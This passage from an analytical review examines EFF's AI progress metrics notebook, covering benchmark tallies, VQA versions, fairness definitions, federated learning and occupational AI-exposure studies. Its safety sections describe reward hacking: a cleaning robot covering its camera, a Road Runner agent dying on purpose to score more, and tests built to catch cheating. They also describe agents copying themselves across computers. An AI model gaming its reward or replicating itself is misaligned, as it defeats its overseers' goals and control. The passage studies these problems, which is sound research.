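| Fairness and privacy | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 62 | 33 | 39 |

The 21% counts every question mark as a failure, even though more than half of the metrics outside Atari have no target for a program to reach. Leaving those out gives 16 solved out of 37, or 43%. Also leaving out the three that somebody declared solved gives 13 out of 34, or 38%. These percentages are all correct, but they measure slightly different things. Leaving out Atari is still the most important adjustment, because its 46 games belong to a single problem.

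The results also depend on which metrics were given targets. No speech metric is marked "not solved", even though the notebook includes a test on which a program made more errors than people. The paper on Deep Speech 2, a later version of Deep Speech, gives human error rates for several of the notebook's tests. On CHiME's real recordings with background noise, people got 11.84% of words wrong and the program got 21.79% wrong. The notebook includes the program's score but gives the metric a question mark. On the harder half of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, the best program in the notebook beat the same paper's human figure by 0.18 percentage points, and that metric is marked as solved.

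### When a new version replaced the test

Researchers replaced the main test of visual question answering (VQA) soon after the notebook began. On the original test, programs could often guess the answer from the question alone. In the notebook's results for cartoon scenes, a "blind" program that read the questions but never saw the pictures got 57.2% on open-ended questions, while a program that also used the pictures got 65.0%. VQA 2.0, released for photographs in December 2016, paired similar pictures that had different answers to the same question, so that such guessing would work less often.

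Eckersley and Nasser drew both versions of VQA on one graph, in different colours, without trying to convert one scale into the other. On VQA 1.0, the best score rose from 58.2% in May 2015 to 66.5% in June 2016, and no later result in the table beat it. On VQA 2.0, the best score rose from 62.27% in December 2016 to 70.34% in July 2017.

The scores of 66.5% and 62.27% both belong to a method called MCB, but they are an imperfect way to compare the versions because they came from different systems. MCB's inventors submitted an ensemble of seven networks that scored 66.5%, while the makers of VQA 2.0 got 62.27% from a version of MCB they trained on their own data. The difference of 4.2 points therefore reflects both the difficulty of the new questions and differences between the two systems.

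The notebook's citation for another VQA 2.0 result allows a second comparison between the old and new versions. An older method scored 54.22% on the new version and, according to the title of its code page, 58.16% on the old one. The drop of 3.9 points is close to MCB's. Two methods are too few for a reliable conversion, but they suggest that programs scored about four points lower on the new test.

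On that estimate, the system that scored 70.34% on VQA 2.0 would have scored about 74% on VQA 1.0, well above the 66.5% record. The system was an ensemble of 30 networks, so some of its lead came from extra computing. Still, the line for VQA 1.0 is very probably flat because teams moved to the new version while their methods kept improving.

Eckersley and Nasser also did not carry the target over to the replacement, VQA 2.0, although people can answer questions about photographs in either version. The open-ended VQA 1.0 metric is marked "not solved", while VQA 2.0 has a question mark instead. On the archived page, they combined two years of an English to German translation test in the same way, with a separate curve for each year and no target line for the added year.

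### A test with new questions every year

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest based on an easier version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a computer by chatting to both. From 2014 the organisers also asked the entrants a set of standard questions and rated each answer as plausible, semi-plausible or implausible. The organisers had to write new questions every year so that programmers couldn't prepare answers. Eckersley and Nasser warned that changing the questions made the metric unstable, but they thought it still gave some indication of progress.

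The best score was 89.2% in 2014, 83.3% in 2015 and 90% in 2016. Several chatbots competed more than once:

| Chatbot | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsuku | 88.3% | 83.3% | 90% |
| Rose | 89.2% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Izar | 88.3% | 76.7% | |
| Tutor | 80.8% | | 78.3% |

All three chatbots that competed in both 2014 and 2015 scored lower in the second year. Three programmers are unlikely to have all made their chatbots worse, so the 2015 questions were probably harder or the marking stricter. The drops ranged from 5 to 14 points, too wide a range to show how much harder the test became. Between 2014 and 2016, Mitsuku gained 1.7 points and Rose lost 11.7, but neither change is good evidence about progress in conversation.

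As a remedy, Eckersley and Nasser suggested that the organisers also put each year's questions to the most successful chatbots from earlier years. If an unchanged program scored 80% on one year's questions and 70% on the next, the difference would be due only to the change in questions. This would have taken the organisers very little effort. EFF could not do it itself because it had only the published scores.

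### Tests that dropped out

The Pascal VOC object detection tests never appear in the taxonomy. In these tests, a program has to find each object in a photograph and draw a box around it. EFF's scraper found 34 results but skipped them, probably because it had no rule for their unit, mAP (mean average precision, which rewards a program for finding the objects without raising false alarms). EFF had still not imported the results when it archived the page.

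The skipped results include one of the biggest advances in vision of the period. In a division of the 2007 test that allowed outside training data, the best score doubled from 29.0% in 2012 to 58.5% in mid-2014, when researchers began using neural networks first trained on ImageNet. The best skipped score in the division that allowed only the contest's own training images was 43.7%. EFF had a particular reason to want these scores, because object detection is more useful than image classification for watching a street.

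The notebook does include MSRC-21, but the results end in 2014. In this test, a program must label every pixel of a photograph as grass, cow, building or one of 18 other categories. The notebook has two metrics for it. The per-pixel score is the percentage of all pixels with the correct label, and the per-class score is that percentage calculated separately for each category and then averaged. If 90% of the pixels are grass and 10% are cow, a program that labels everything as grass gets 90% per pixel but only 50% per class.

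The best per-pixel score reached 87.0% in 2010, and no later entry beat it. But the best per-class score kept rising, from 77.0% in 2010 to 80.9% in 2014, so programs were still getting better at the smaller or rarer categories.

Researchers had probably lost interest in MSRC-21 by 2015, since larger collections were available and EFF was still getting plenty of CIFAR-10 results from the same source. Both metrics have a question mark, as does YouTube-8M, a video dataset that was less than a year old when the notebook launched. A reader could not tell from the mark alone whether researchers had dropped a test or were just starting to use it.

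### What a flat line can mean

As the CIFAR graphs showed, a flat line can reflect a ceiling, lost interest or missing results. Results that fall short of the record sometimes help to tell which. MNIST had clearly reached a ceiling. Its best error rate, 0.21%, dates from June 2013, and none of the 25 later results in the table beat it. Researchers were still using the test, but only about 21 errors in 10,000 digits were left to remove.

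If the points themselves stop, as on MSRC-21, a ceiling is less likely, but the graph doesn't show whether researchers lost interest or data is missing. Eckersley and Nasser made this harder to determine in *AI metrics* by preferring results near the record, which gave volunteers less reason to enter the ordinary results that would show whether anyone was still using an old test.

Even a graph with recent points can mislead, as the missing DenseNet result on CIFAR-100 shows. A note giving the date of the last search for new results would have helped with all of these graphs and taken a few minutes to add.

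### Putting the tests on one scale

A later group of researchers tried to solve the problem of tests that wear out by joining them together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind paid for the work. They estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark on the same scale, with this equation:

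score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b controls how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Predicted scores depend on the difference between capability and difficulty, not on either value alone, just as chess predictions depend on the difference between Elo ratings. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The equation predicts that GPT-4 will score 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 will score 93%. The gap is only ten points, despite the large difference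 in capability, because the test is easy for both models. A harder test can separate them much more clearly.

The links come from models tested on several benchmarks. If the same models are tested on an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. A model tested only on the new benchmark can then be compared with a model tested only on the old one. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because it would provide too few links.

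If α is the same for both versions of VQA, the equation gives version 2.0 a difficulty 0.18/α higher than version 1.0 based on MCB's scores, and 0.16/α higher based on the older method's scores. Using the average of the two, 70.3% on version 2.0 converts to about 74% on version 1.0, nearly the same as adding four points. The equation matters more near the top of the scale, where adding four points to a score of 98% would give more than 100%.

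The main assumption is that a single number can describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues admit that this is false and defend it as the simplest version of the method to try. It works better than one might expect, and their rankings broadly match what people find when they use the models. But several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

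The method would not have worked on the whole of EFF's notebook, because most of the systems in it handled only one kind of task. Nine image classifiers have scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and a test of house numbers, so they could link those four tests, although researchers trained a separate network for each. Deep Speech 2 could link six speech tests, and the Atari algorithms could link dozens of games once their raw scores were converted. But no system in the notebook links images to speech or speech to Atari, so the equation would fit the data equally well if 10 were added to the capability of every speech system and the difficulty of every speech test.

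Separate curves were also better suited to EFF's question about which types of AI needed attention. A combined index might rise because programs had improved at Atari, translation or speech recognition, which have very different consequences for privacy. Linking would have been most useful between versions of the same test, such as VQA 1.0 and 2.0, where the task stayed the same and the notebook already had results for two methods on both versions.

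## Which problems did it list without being able to measure them?

Linking tests together requires scores, but most of the notebook's problems had no metric. Eckersley and Nasser counted 34 such problems out of 58. That count overstates the gap a little, because ten of the 34 are headings, such as "Vision", whose subproblems do have metrics. For the other 24, neither the problem nor any of its subproblems has a metric.

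Fifteen of those 24 concern safety, computer security, fairness or explaining a program's decisions, the subjects closest to EFF's policy work. Even the pedestrian detection datasets, the only metrics with the safety tag, have no scores. A detector that misses fewer pedestrians usually raises more false alarms, so its result is a curve, and Eckersley and Nasser had not decided how to put a curve on one of their scales.

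The EFF listed these problems anyway because it wanted other people to design the missing tests. Some problems had no test, but others had one whose results nobody had entered. The notebook's count combines the two, describing the missing metrics as "either not in this notebook, or none in the open literature". The entry on learning a new task without forgetting an old one, for example, only needed someone to enter results from the December 2016 paper it links to, which had already tested a program on a series of Atari games.

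Eckersley and Nasser also drafted some metrics and then disabled them. Three were for transfer between arcade games and, according to a comment in the code, needed a clearer definition, such as playing Galaga well after training on Xenon 2. Leaving them out was sensible, since a vague metric can lead people to work on the score and stop thinking about the problem, which can do more harm than an empty entry.

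### The safety branch

The top problem in this branch is knowing how to build general AI agents that behave as expected. It has seven direct subproblems, five from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). That paper covers accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

A side effect is damage that a robot's objective does not cover. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. A robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess could hack that reward by switching off its camera or covering the mess with something it can't see through.

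Scalable supervision is about objectives that are impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it can't ask everybody in the office about every object, so it has to learn the difference from a few answers. Amodei and colleagues call this "scalable supervision" in their abstract and "scalable oversight" in the rest of the paper.

A comment in the notebook's code describes the same problem much more broadly, as "teaching ML systems ethics and morality". The robot would still need to find out who owned the phone even if everybody agreed about right and wrong. Eckersley and Nasser listed one further problem under this one, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works with a person and has to infer what that person wants.

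Safe exploration would let a cleaning robot try different ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to new environments means that a robot trained in an office should detect when it is on a factory floor, where the behavior it learned could be dangerous.

One of the other two subproblems concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a program, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. The notebook's entry links to a paper from December 2013, and its note on how well people resist such tricks breaks off mid-sentence. EFF's MNIST table already included a paper on altered digits that gives error rates for two networks, and EFF could have used either network's results to start a table for this subproblem.

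The last subproblem is how to stop an autonomous agent from copying itself without limit, and its entry cites no source. An agent with the job of keeping a website running, for example, might copy itself to more and more computers as a precaution. Testing could show that a safeguard against this had failed, but not that it would always work.

### Why side effects were hard to score

Side effects look easier to measure than they are. The obvious approach is to penalise the robot for the difference between the room now and the room at the start:

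penalty = d(s_t, s_0)

Here s_0 is the state of the room at the start, s_t is its state at time t, and d is some measure of the distance between them. Amodei and colleagues point out that this robot would also try to stop everybody else from changing the room, because it would be penalized for their changes too.

One can instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That excludes changes made by other people, but "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box can cause harm. The result also depends on how the program describes the room, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as always changing.

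The robot's influence is also hard to measure. "Empowerment" measures, in bits, how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the agent can press it or not. If somebody in the room writes down everything the agent does, empowerment is at its maximum, though the notes may affect nobody. More volunteers would not have filled this entry, because researchers did not yet know what to measure.

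Soon after the September build, a set of small simulated worlds called the AI Safety Gridworlds provided a partial test. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a task in which the agent has to get from one place to another without changing its world in a way it can't reverse. The test works because its designers chose the harm in advance, but the original difficulty was that an office contains more things an agent could break than anyone can list.

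### The Road Runner that died for points

The notebook's only worked example of a safety problem comes from the Atari game Road Runner, in which the player collects birdseed while running away from a coyote. Programs that learn from points often learn to die on purpose at the right moment, because this sends them back to replay part of level 1, where they can score more than they would on level 2, which they have not yet mastered.

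The example comes from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), co-written by Owain Evans, who also contributed to the notebook. A person watched the game for about four and a half hours and blocked every move that was about to lose a life on level 1. The team then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions and take over from the person.

The first version failed after 16 million frames, when the player program learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably missed this because the position looked unlike the examples it had learned from. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data and trained it again. Deaths then fell to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

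That is a fiftyfold improvement, but the program still died. Eckersley and Nasser wrote that "human oversight overcomes this problem", which overstates the result. The method did prevent every catastrophe in two other games, Pong and Space Invaders, where Saunders and colleagues had chosen simpler catastrophes to avoid.

They also worked out how much human time the method would need:

C = t × ρ × N

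C is the total time, t is the time a person needs to judge one frame, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to learn from, and ρ is the number of frames a person must watch for each catastrophe. In Pong, the Blocker had to learn a simple rule, to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and C was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But programs attempt fewer catastrophes as they improve, and ρ in Pong later rose to about 100,000. If the program had attempted catastrophes that rarely from the start, a person would have had to watch for 110 days.

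EFF embedded a video from this experiment but entered no measurement, although deaths per frame would have been a good metric. The notebook lists Road Runner among its solved Atari games, but a game score doesn't show whether a program got its points by dying.

### Fairness, and a mislabelled solution

In the fairness section, EFF wrote that biased decisions are "severe and widespread" in criminal justice, education policy, insurance and lending. The code just below that marks correcting classifiers for omitted-variable bias as a solved problem. EFF illustrated this kind of bias with postal codes. The code also marks the problem's two metrics as solved, but only because a method existed.

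Eckersley and Nasser listed three standards for a fair classifier. Two of their labels do not match the definitions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which they cite for one of the metrics.

| What must be equal between groups | Label in the notebook | Name in Hardt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who get a given prediction | "affirmative action" | demographic parity |
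| Both kinds of error | "demographic parity" | equalized odds |
| Wrongful refusals only | "equal opportunity" | equal opportunity |

The third label is right as long as a "false positive" means a false adverse prediction, for example that a reliable borrower will default.

The difference between the first two rows is large whenever the groups differ in the outcome being predicted. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 80 would repay and 20 would default. In group B, 40 would repay and 60 would default. Two lenders then decide as follows:

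| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First lender: approves people who would repay | 72 of 80 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| First lender: approves people who would default | 2 of 20 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| First lender: all approvals | 74% | 42% |
| Second lender: approves people who would repay | 60 of 80 (75%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Second lender: approves people who would default | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
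| Second lender: all approvals | 60% | 60% |

The first lender makes both kinds of error equally often in the two groups, which is equalized odds. The second approves the same share of each group, which is demographic parity, by refusing a quarter of the reliable borrowers in group A. Anyone who read in the notebook that demographic parity was solved would have expected the method to produce the second result, but it produces the first.

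The confusion probably also explains a wrong link. For the metric on equal rates of both errors, EFF cited a 2013 paper by Zemel and others. Hardt and colleagues describe that paper as a way to achieve demographic parity, and *iFair* (2018) lists statistical parity, another name for it, among its aims. The paper by Hardt and colleagues would have been the right source for both metrics.

The choice of standard also affects how much profit a lender makes. Hardt and colleagues applied the standards to a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected characteristic. In their model, a lender kept 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

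Their method leaves the original scoring system alone and adjusts the decisions afterwards, mainly by setting a separate cut-off for each group. They said that meeting their standard doesn't conclusively prove fairness. They constructed two cases with identical statistics, one where the best score uses a person's group directly and one where it uses only something like income. A test that looks only at predictions, outcomes and group membership can't distinguish these cases, so equal error rates don't show that anyone has corrected for an omitted variable. The effect of Zemel's approach on fairness in practice was also unsettled, and *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) called for more research on it.

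Two related problems had no metric. One is building systems that recognise subtler biases than those the law covers, as attentive people sometimes do. The other is fairness towards people who protect their privacy. They give false names, block trackers or feed them inaccurate data, and an algorithm may put them at a disadvantage for it. The "solved" method would not help, because a lender has to know each person's group to apply that group's cut-off, and these people are trying not to be identified.

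### Federated learning as a privacy guarantee

The notebook's other privacy problem is training a system on private data "without transferring sensitive facts into the model". Its only metric is federated learning, which is marked as solved, with a link to *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016).

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and returns the changed model, and the server takes an average:

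new model = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k is the model from phone k, n_k is the number of examples on that phone, and n is the total number of examples. The photographs and messages never leave the phones.

McMahan and colleagues claimed privacy advantages for this method and left stronger guarantees to future work. They noted that in a simple model that counts words, the changes a phone sends back can reveal exactly which words its owner typed. The method also doesn't address the problem as EFF stated it, because it controls where the data sits during training, but the finished model can still memorise a sensitive fact. The mark was therefore wrong when EFF made it.

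Later researchers turned the leak into an attack called gradient inversion. The attacker guesses the private data, calculates the update it would have produced, and adjusts the guess until that update matches the real one. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) treats it as settled that keeping data on local devices does not by itself ensure privacy.

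The notebook's entry mentions "thresholded updates", which suggests that each phone trims what it sends. This is also weak protection. *CENSOR* (2025) reports that capping the size of an update is often ineffective against these attacks, and that sending only part of it does not always work. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), the standard defence for systems without a central server is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result hardly depends on any one person's data. The noise often makes the model considerably less useful.

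Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that in practice the attack is unlikely to recover images from modern, performance-optimised systems, even when an update comes from a single image. They assumed that the server follows the rules and only tries to learn what it can, and they excluded attackers who already have good statistical knowledge of the data. These exclusions are substantial, since a company that runs the server could break the rules.

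Valadi and colleagues also describe a project affected by this uncertainty, in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would need to return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the models they exchanged might expose sensitive information, and the project ended without an extension. A hospital therefore needs an assessment of its own set-up, and marking the problem "solved" would not provide one.

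### One system for everything

The notebook has no scores for its most ambitious metric, whose full text is "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system". The metric is listed under the problem of building systems that can do a wide range of tasks.

The idea behind it is good because the metric requires breadth, which the other 133 do not, and it gets harder whenever somebody solves another problem.

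Eckersley and Nasser did not say what counts as a single system, so a program with a separate solver for every task and a switch to choose between them would arguably pass. "Solved problems" is also unclear. At most five of the tagged problems count as solved, compared with 62 metrics, and three of those metrics are fairness and privacy methods, which a system can't "solve" in the way it solves chess.

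The metric also has only two possible results, so it could not show progress. Counting how many of the solved metrics one trained system could pass would have shown it. In 2017 that count would have been one or zero for most systems. DeepMind's Gato, a single network from 2022 that learned 604 tasks, matched average human scores on 23 Atari games, half as many as the notebook had counted as solved in 2017.

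### Which of these problems have tests now

The clearest progress since then has been in measuring robustness to adversarial examples. RobustBench, a standard leaderboard since 2020, ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand small, calculated changes to their input images. WILDS, a collection of datasets from 2021, tests robustness to new environments. In one dataset, for example, the test pictures come from a different hospital than the training pictures. Each covers only part of the problem that EFF named.

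The tests for reward hacking are newer and less proven. ImpossibleBench, from 2025, gives a model programming tasks whose automatic checks contradict the written instructions, so the model can pass only by ignoring the instructions. This solves the Road Runner problem, because a high score is evidence of cheating.

Researchers have run many experiments on side effects and scalable supervision without settling on a common score. Anyone with the right data can calculate all three fairness standards in the table above, but people disagree about which one a lender or a court should meet. Researchers mostly test federated learning by attacking it. Valadi and colleagues designed a less demanding check that grades how vulnerable a system is, but one attack's failure is still little evidence that the next will fail.

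*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reviewed methods for evaluating AI safety and warned that benchmarks often fail to show a system's full capabilities or predict how it will behave in use. In the post announcing the review, Grey and Segerie called the science of these evaluations "still nascent", though they thought it had advanced a good deal in two years.

Even self-copying, the one safety subproblem for which EFF cited no source, now has a test. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which checks whether a model can carry out the separate steps of self-copying, such as obtaining computing power and copying its own files to another machine. The test measures whether an agent could reproduce itself, but EFF had asked whether anybody knew how to stop an agent from doing so.

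## Who used the data, and for what?

EFF had hoped that others would design the missing tests, but the people who reused its notebook wanted the parts that already had scores. Stanford's AI Index took speech recognition results from it, and the developers of Papers with Code wrote a program to import its tables. Three researchers used ten of its categories to measure which jobs are most exposed to AI.

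### The first AI Index

On 30 November 2017, Stanford announced the first AI Index, now an annual report on the state of the field. According to Stanford News (2017), it tracked at least 18 indicators of activity, such as course enrolments, start-ups and job openings. It also assessed progress towards human-level performance in areas including speech recognition, question answering and computer vision. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science, complained that people discussing AI were "flying blind" for lack of data. EFF had started its notebook for a similar reason.

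The AI Index names EFF among its data providers and credits it with the literature review behind the speech recognition chart. The chart tracks results on Switchboard, the set of recorded telephone calls. Tech Monitor reported the chart's main result as 95% of speech recognised, the same as people. EFF recorded error rates, so 95% corresponds to an error rate of about 5%. That rounded figure fits both IBM's 5.5% and the 5.1% that Microsoft reported in August 2017, but only Microsoft's result equals the lower of the two human error rates.

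Taking the speech data from EFF was sensible because speech teams published their Switchboard scores in separate papers, whereas ImageNet had official contest results and SQuAD had a public leaderboard. But Eckersley and Nasser seem to have taken many of EFF's Switchboard scores from Synnaeve's list rather than from the papers. A score could therefore pass from a paper to Synnaeve, then to EFF, Stanford and the press, without anyone checking the paper again.

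### Papers with Code

Papers with Code, a later website that tracked research results, also drew on the notebook. Its developers published *sota extractor* ("SOTA" is short for state of the art), a set of programs that collects public tables of results and converts them to one format. One program handles only EFF's data. The developers described the notebook as a "great report" on a small number of tasks. *sota extractor* also used other sources, including the SQuAD leaderboard and NLP-progress, a collection of language results compiled by hand. The project's entry in the Ecosyste.ms directory says it was created on 7 December 2018, about ten months after the last result that EFF is known to have added.

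EFF's JSON export and licence made this kind of reuse easy, and its format is similar to that of Papers with Code. A problem becomes a "task", a subproblem becomes a "subtask", and a measurement becomes a row in a table of results. Papers with Code handled SQuAD more neatly because one row could hold both exact match and F1, which EFF had to split between two metrics. It also had room for links to a system's code.

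However, the new format had no fields for tags, targets or whether a problem was solved. It had a field for a row's main paper but none for EFF's "algorithm from" label, which marked a score as second-hand. The result was close to a flat list of benchmarks, with some nesting. The program's existence shows that the developers set out to import EFF's data, but not how many of the scores ever appeared on the website.

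Neither of these projects used the notebook to predict anything, although Data Skeptic had recommended it for forecasting trends in AI. Of the known uses, the work on jobs came closest to forecasting.

### Measured progress and jobs, 2018

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and two business school researchers, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, used the data in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018). They linked progress in AI to the abilities people use at work, then added up the effects for each occupation. They estimated which job descriptions had changed most because of AI between 2010 and 2015, and checked the estimates against the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' scheduled update of the descriptions in 2016.

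Answering this question about the past required knowing how far each kind of AI had advanced, which EFF's scores showed. Some of the data covered the period well. The vision tables are fullest up to the beginning of 2016, when Benenson's results seem to end. There was much less data on reading comprehension, because the SQuAD scores begin only in November 2016.

Measuring progress this way is difficult because there is no natural way to compare a fall in ImageNet errors with a rise in chess ratings. Wrong dates can also distort the results. The notebook puts the biggest advance on the Atari game Asterix in December 2015, but it probably belongs in April 2016. If so, a study that used that table and stopped at the end of 2015 would have wrongly included the advance.

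Felten, Raj and Seamans developed the approach further in a 2019 working paper, *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. By 2021 they had replaced "impact" with the more cautious "exposure" and made a larger change to the method.

### Categories without scores, 2021

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, no longer used measured progress. Their measure, AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), was meant to be forward-looking. It uses EFF's categories but not its scores, so errors in the notebook can affect it only by changing which categories qualify.

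They chose the ten applications of AI for which EFF had recorded activity and progress from 2010 onwards. Two are abstract strategy games and real-time video games. Three involve pictures: recognising what is in them, answering questions about them, and generating new ones. Three involve text: translation, reading comprehension, and language modelling (predicting or imitating human language). Two involve sound: speech recognition and "instrumental track recognition".

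Felten and colleagues believed the ten AI applications they selected were growing fastest and most likely to be used in the medium term. They acknowledged in a footnote that EFF's project had been less active since 2017, but thought the ten were still a fair selection.

The rule favoured whatever EFF had managed to measure. The notebook includes writing software as a problem, but the list omits it, probably because the September build has no scores for Card2Code. Anyone ranking jobs by their exposure to AI would now want to include it.

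Felten and colleagues also trusted the notebook more than they should have. They wrote that EFF included only data from verified sources that document proof of their findings, but Deep Blue's chess rating came from Quora, and the best score on the TIMIT speech test had no source. This hardly matters for a list of categories, but it would be a concern for a measure based on the scores.

### How the exposure score works

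O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, provides the link between AI and jobs. It describes occupations in terms of 52 abilities, from oral comprehension and deductive reasoning to manual dexterity and static strength.

The team first surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They used the answers to calculate how closely each of the 10 applications is related to each of the 52 abilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, which produced 520 numbers.

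The second step adds up the ten numbers for each ability:

A_j = Σ x_ij

Here x_ij is the relatedness of application i to ability j, and A_j is the ability's total exposure, which ranges from 0 to 10. An ability with a relatedness of 0.5 to all ten applications would have an exposure of 5.

In the third step, Felten and colleagues weighted the abilities for each occupation. O*NET rates both how important an ability is to a job and how much of it the job needs, which they call the ability's prevalence. They divided each rating by its maximum, 5 for importance and 7 for prevalence, and multiplied the results. For chief executives, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 and a prevalence of 4.88, so its weight is 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.63. Static strength has a prevalence of 0 for them, so its weight is 0.

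The exposure of occupation k is then the weighted average over all 52 abilities:

AIOE_k = Σ (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ (L_jk × I_jk)

L_jk and I_jk are the scaled prevalence and importance of ability j in occupation k. An example with three abilities and invented numbers shows what the division does.

| Ability | Exposure | Weight for a physicist | Weight for a surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
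| Near vision | 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Manual dexterity | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

physicist = (4.2 + 1.5 + 0.2) / 1.1 = 5.9 / 1.1 = 5.4

surgeon = (3.6 + 3.0 + 1.2) / 1.8 = 7.8 / 1.8 = 4.3

The surgeon has the higher total, 7.8 against 5.9, because surgery depends heavily on all three abilities, while physics depends mainly on one. Dividing by the weights removes that advantage. In the real data, surgeons had the third highest total of all occupations and physicists the fourth, but after the division physicists came 61st and surgeons 387th. The 2018 method lacked this correction, so it tended to overstate the exposure of jobs that require a wide range of abilities.

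Finally, the team rescaled the results for 774 occupations so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. A negative score therefore means that an occupation is less exposed to AI than average, not that AI protects it.

### Why music counts as much as translation

"Instrumental track recognition" is an odd inclusion in a study of the labour market. It almost certainly comes from the notebook's only music metric, which was very probably there because Yann Bayle, one of the volunteers who helped Eckersley and Nasser, worked on the subject.

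The ten applications had to show progress since 2010. Music met this requirement but arguably should not have, since it seemed to show progress only because the notebook gave each score the date of its method instead of the date of the test.

Each of the ten applications has the same weight in the sum. Real-time video games supply most of the notebook's measurements yet count no more than translation, which sensibly keeps the many Atari results from dominating the sum. But equal weighting also makes music, with one metric and four measurements, count as much as speech recognition.

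Music may also have been a late addition. Felten and colleagues list nine applications, without music, when they describe the survey, but their formula and their table of definitions both have ten. The shorter list is probably left over from an earlier draft.

Giving music equal weight does less harm than one might expect. If the survey had found music equally related to all 52 abilities, it would have added the same amount to every occupation, and the final rescaling would have removed it. Music can change the ranking only if it is more closely related to some abilities than to others. Suppose its relatedness is 0.9 for hearing sensitivity and 0.1 for everything else. A job in which hearing makes up 5% of the total weight would then gain 0.04 points (0.05 × 0.8) over a job that doesn't need it, far less than the gap of about one point between the invented physicist and surgeon. Most jobs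 use hearing to a similar degree, so the actual differences would usually be even smaller.

### What the index shows

Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries have the highest exposure. Dancers have the lowest, followed by fitness trainers and painters' helpers. The ranking mostly follows how much a job depends on cognitive abilities. Accountants and mathematical technicians both have a cognitive share of 80%, but accountants are at the 99th percentile and the technicians only at the 68th. The difference comes from the other 20%, which for accountants consists mostly of sensory abilities such as vision. Survey respondents linked these to AI more closely than physical abilities.

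Felten and colleagues also averaged the scores by industry and by county, using 2019 employment figures. Finance, accounting, insurance and legal services had some of the highest scores. Urban counties were generally more exposed than rural ones, though Iowa had several exceptions.

### Objections and replies

Equal weighting is easy to criticize even apart from music. Image recognition and visual question answering overlap heavily, so counting both gives extra weight to the same abilities. Felten and colleagues replied that any other weights would have been arbitrary. They also said that different sets of applications give largely the same results, because all of the applications are most closely related to cognitive and sensory abilities.

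That answers the complaint about weights. But if almost any selection of AI applications produces a similar ranking, the ranking contains very little information about AI. It would mostly measure how much a job depends on thinking and perceiving, and someone could probably have produced a similar ranking without EFF's notebook.

The survey is another weak point, since gig workers are not experts on what AI can do. The team found that respondents with graduate degrees, or with degrees in computer science or engineering, gave consistent answers. This eases the concern that respondents were careless, but it is weaker evidence against misconceptions that educated people share.

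Felten and colleagues conceded that they had ignored combinations of applications because these could interact in too many ways. This omission could matter a lot for particular jobs. For example, a program that both recognises speech and translates it is a greater threat to an interpreter than two programs that each do only one of these tasks.

They also compared the index with job advertisements and found that employers asked for AI skills more often when hiring for more exposed occupations. This is evidence that the scores are related to something real, but these employers may want people to build or use AI systems, which is different from AI doing the work.

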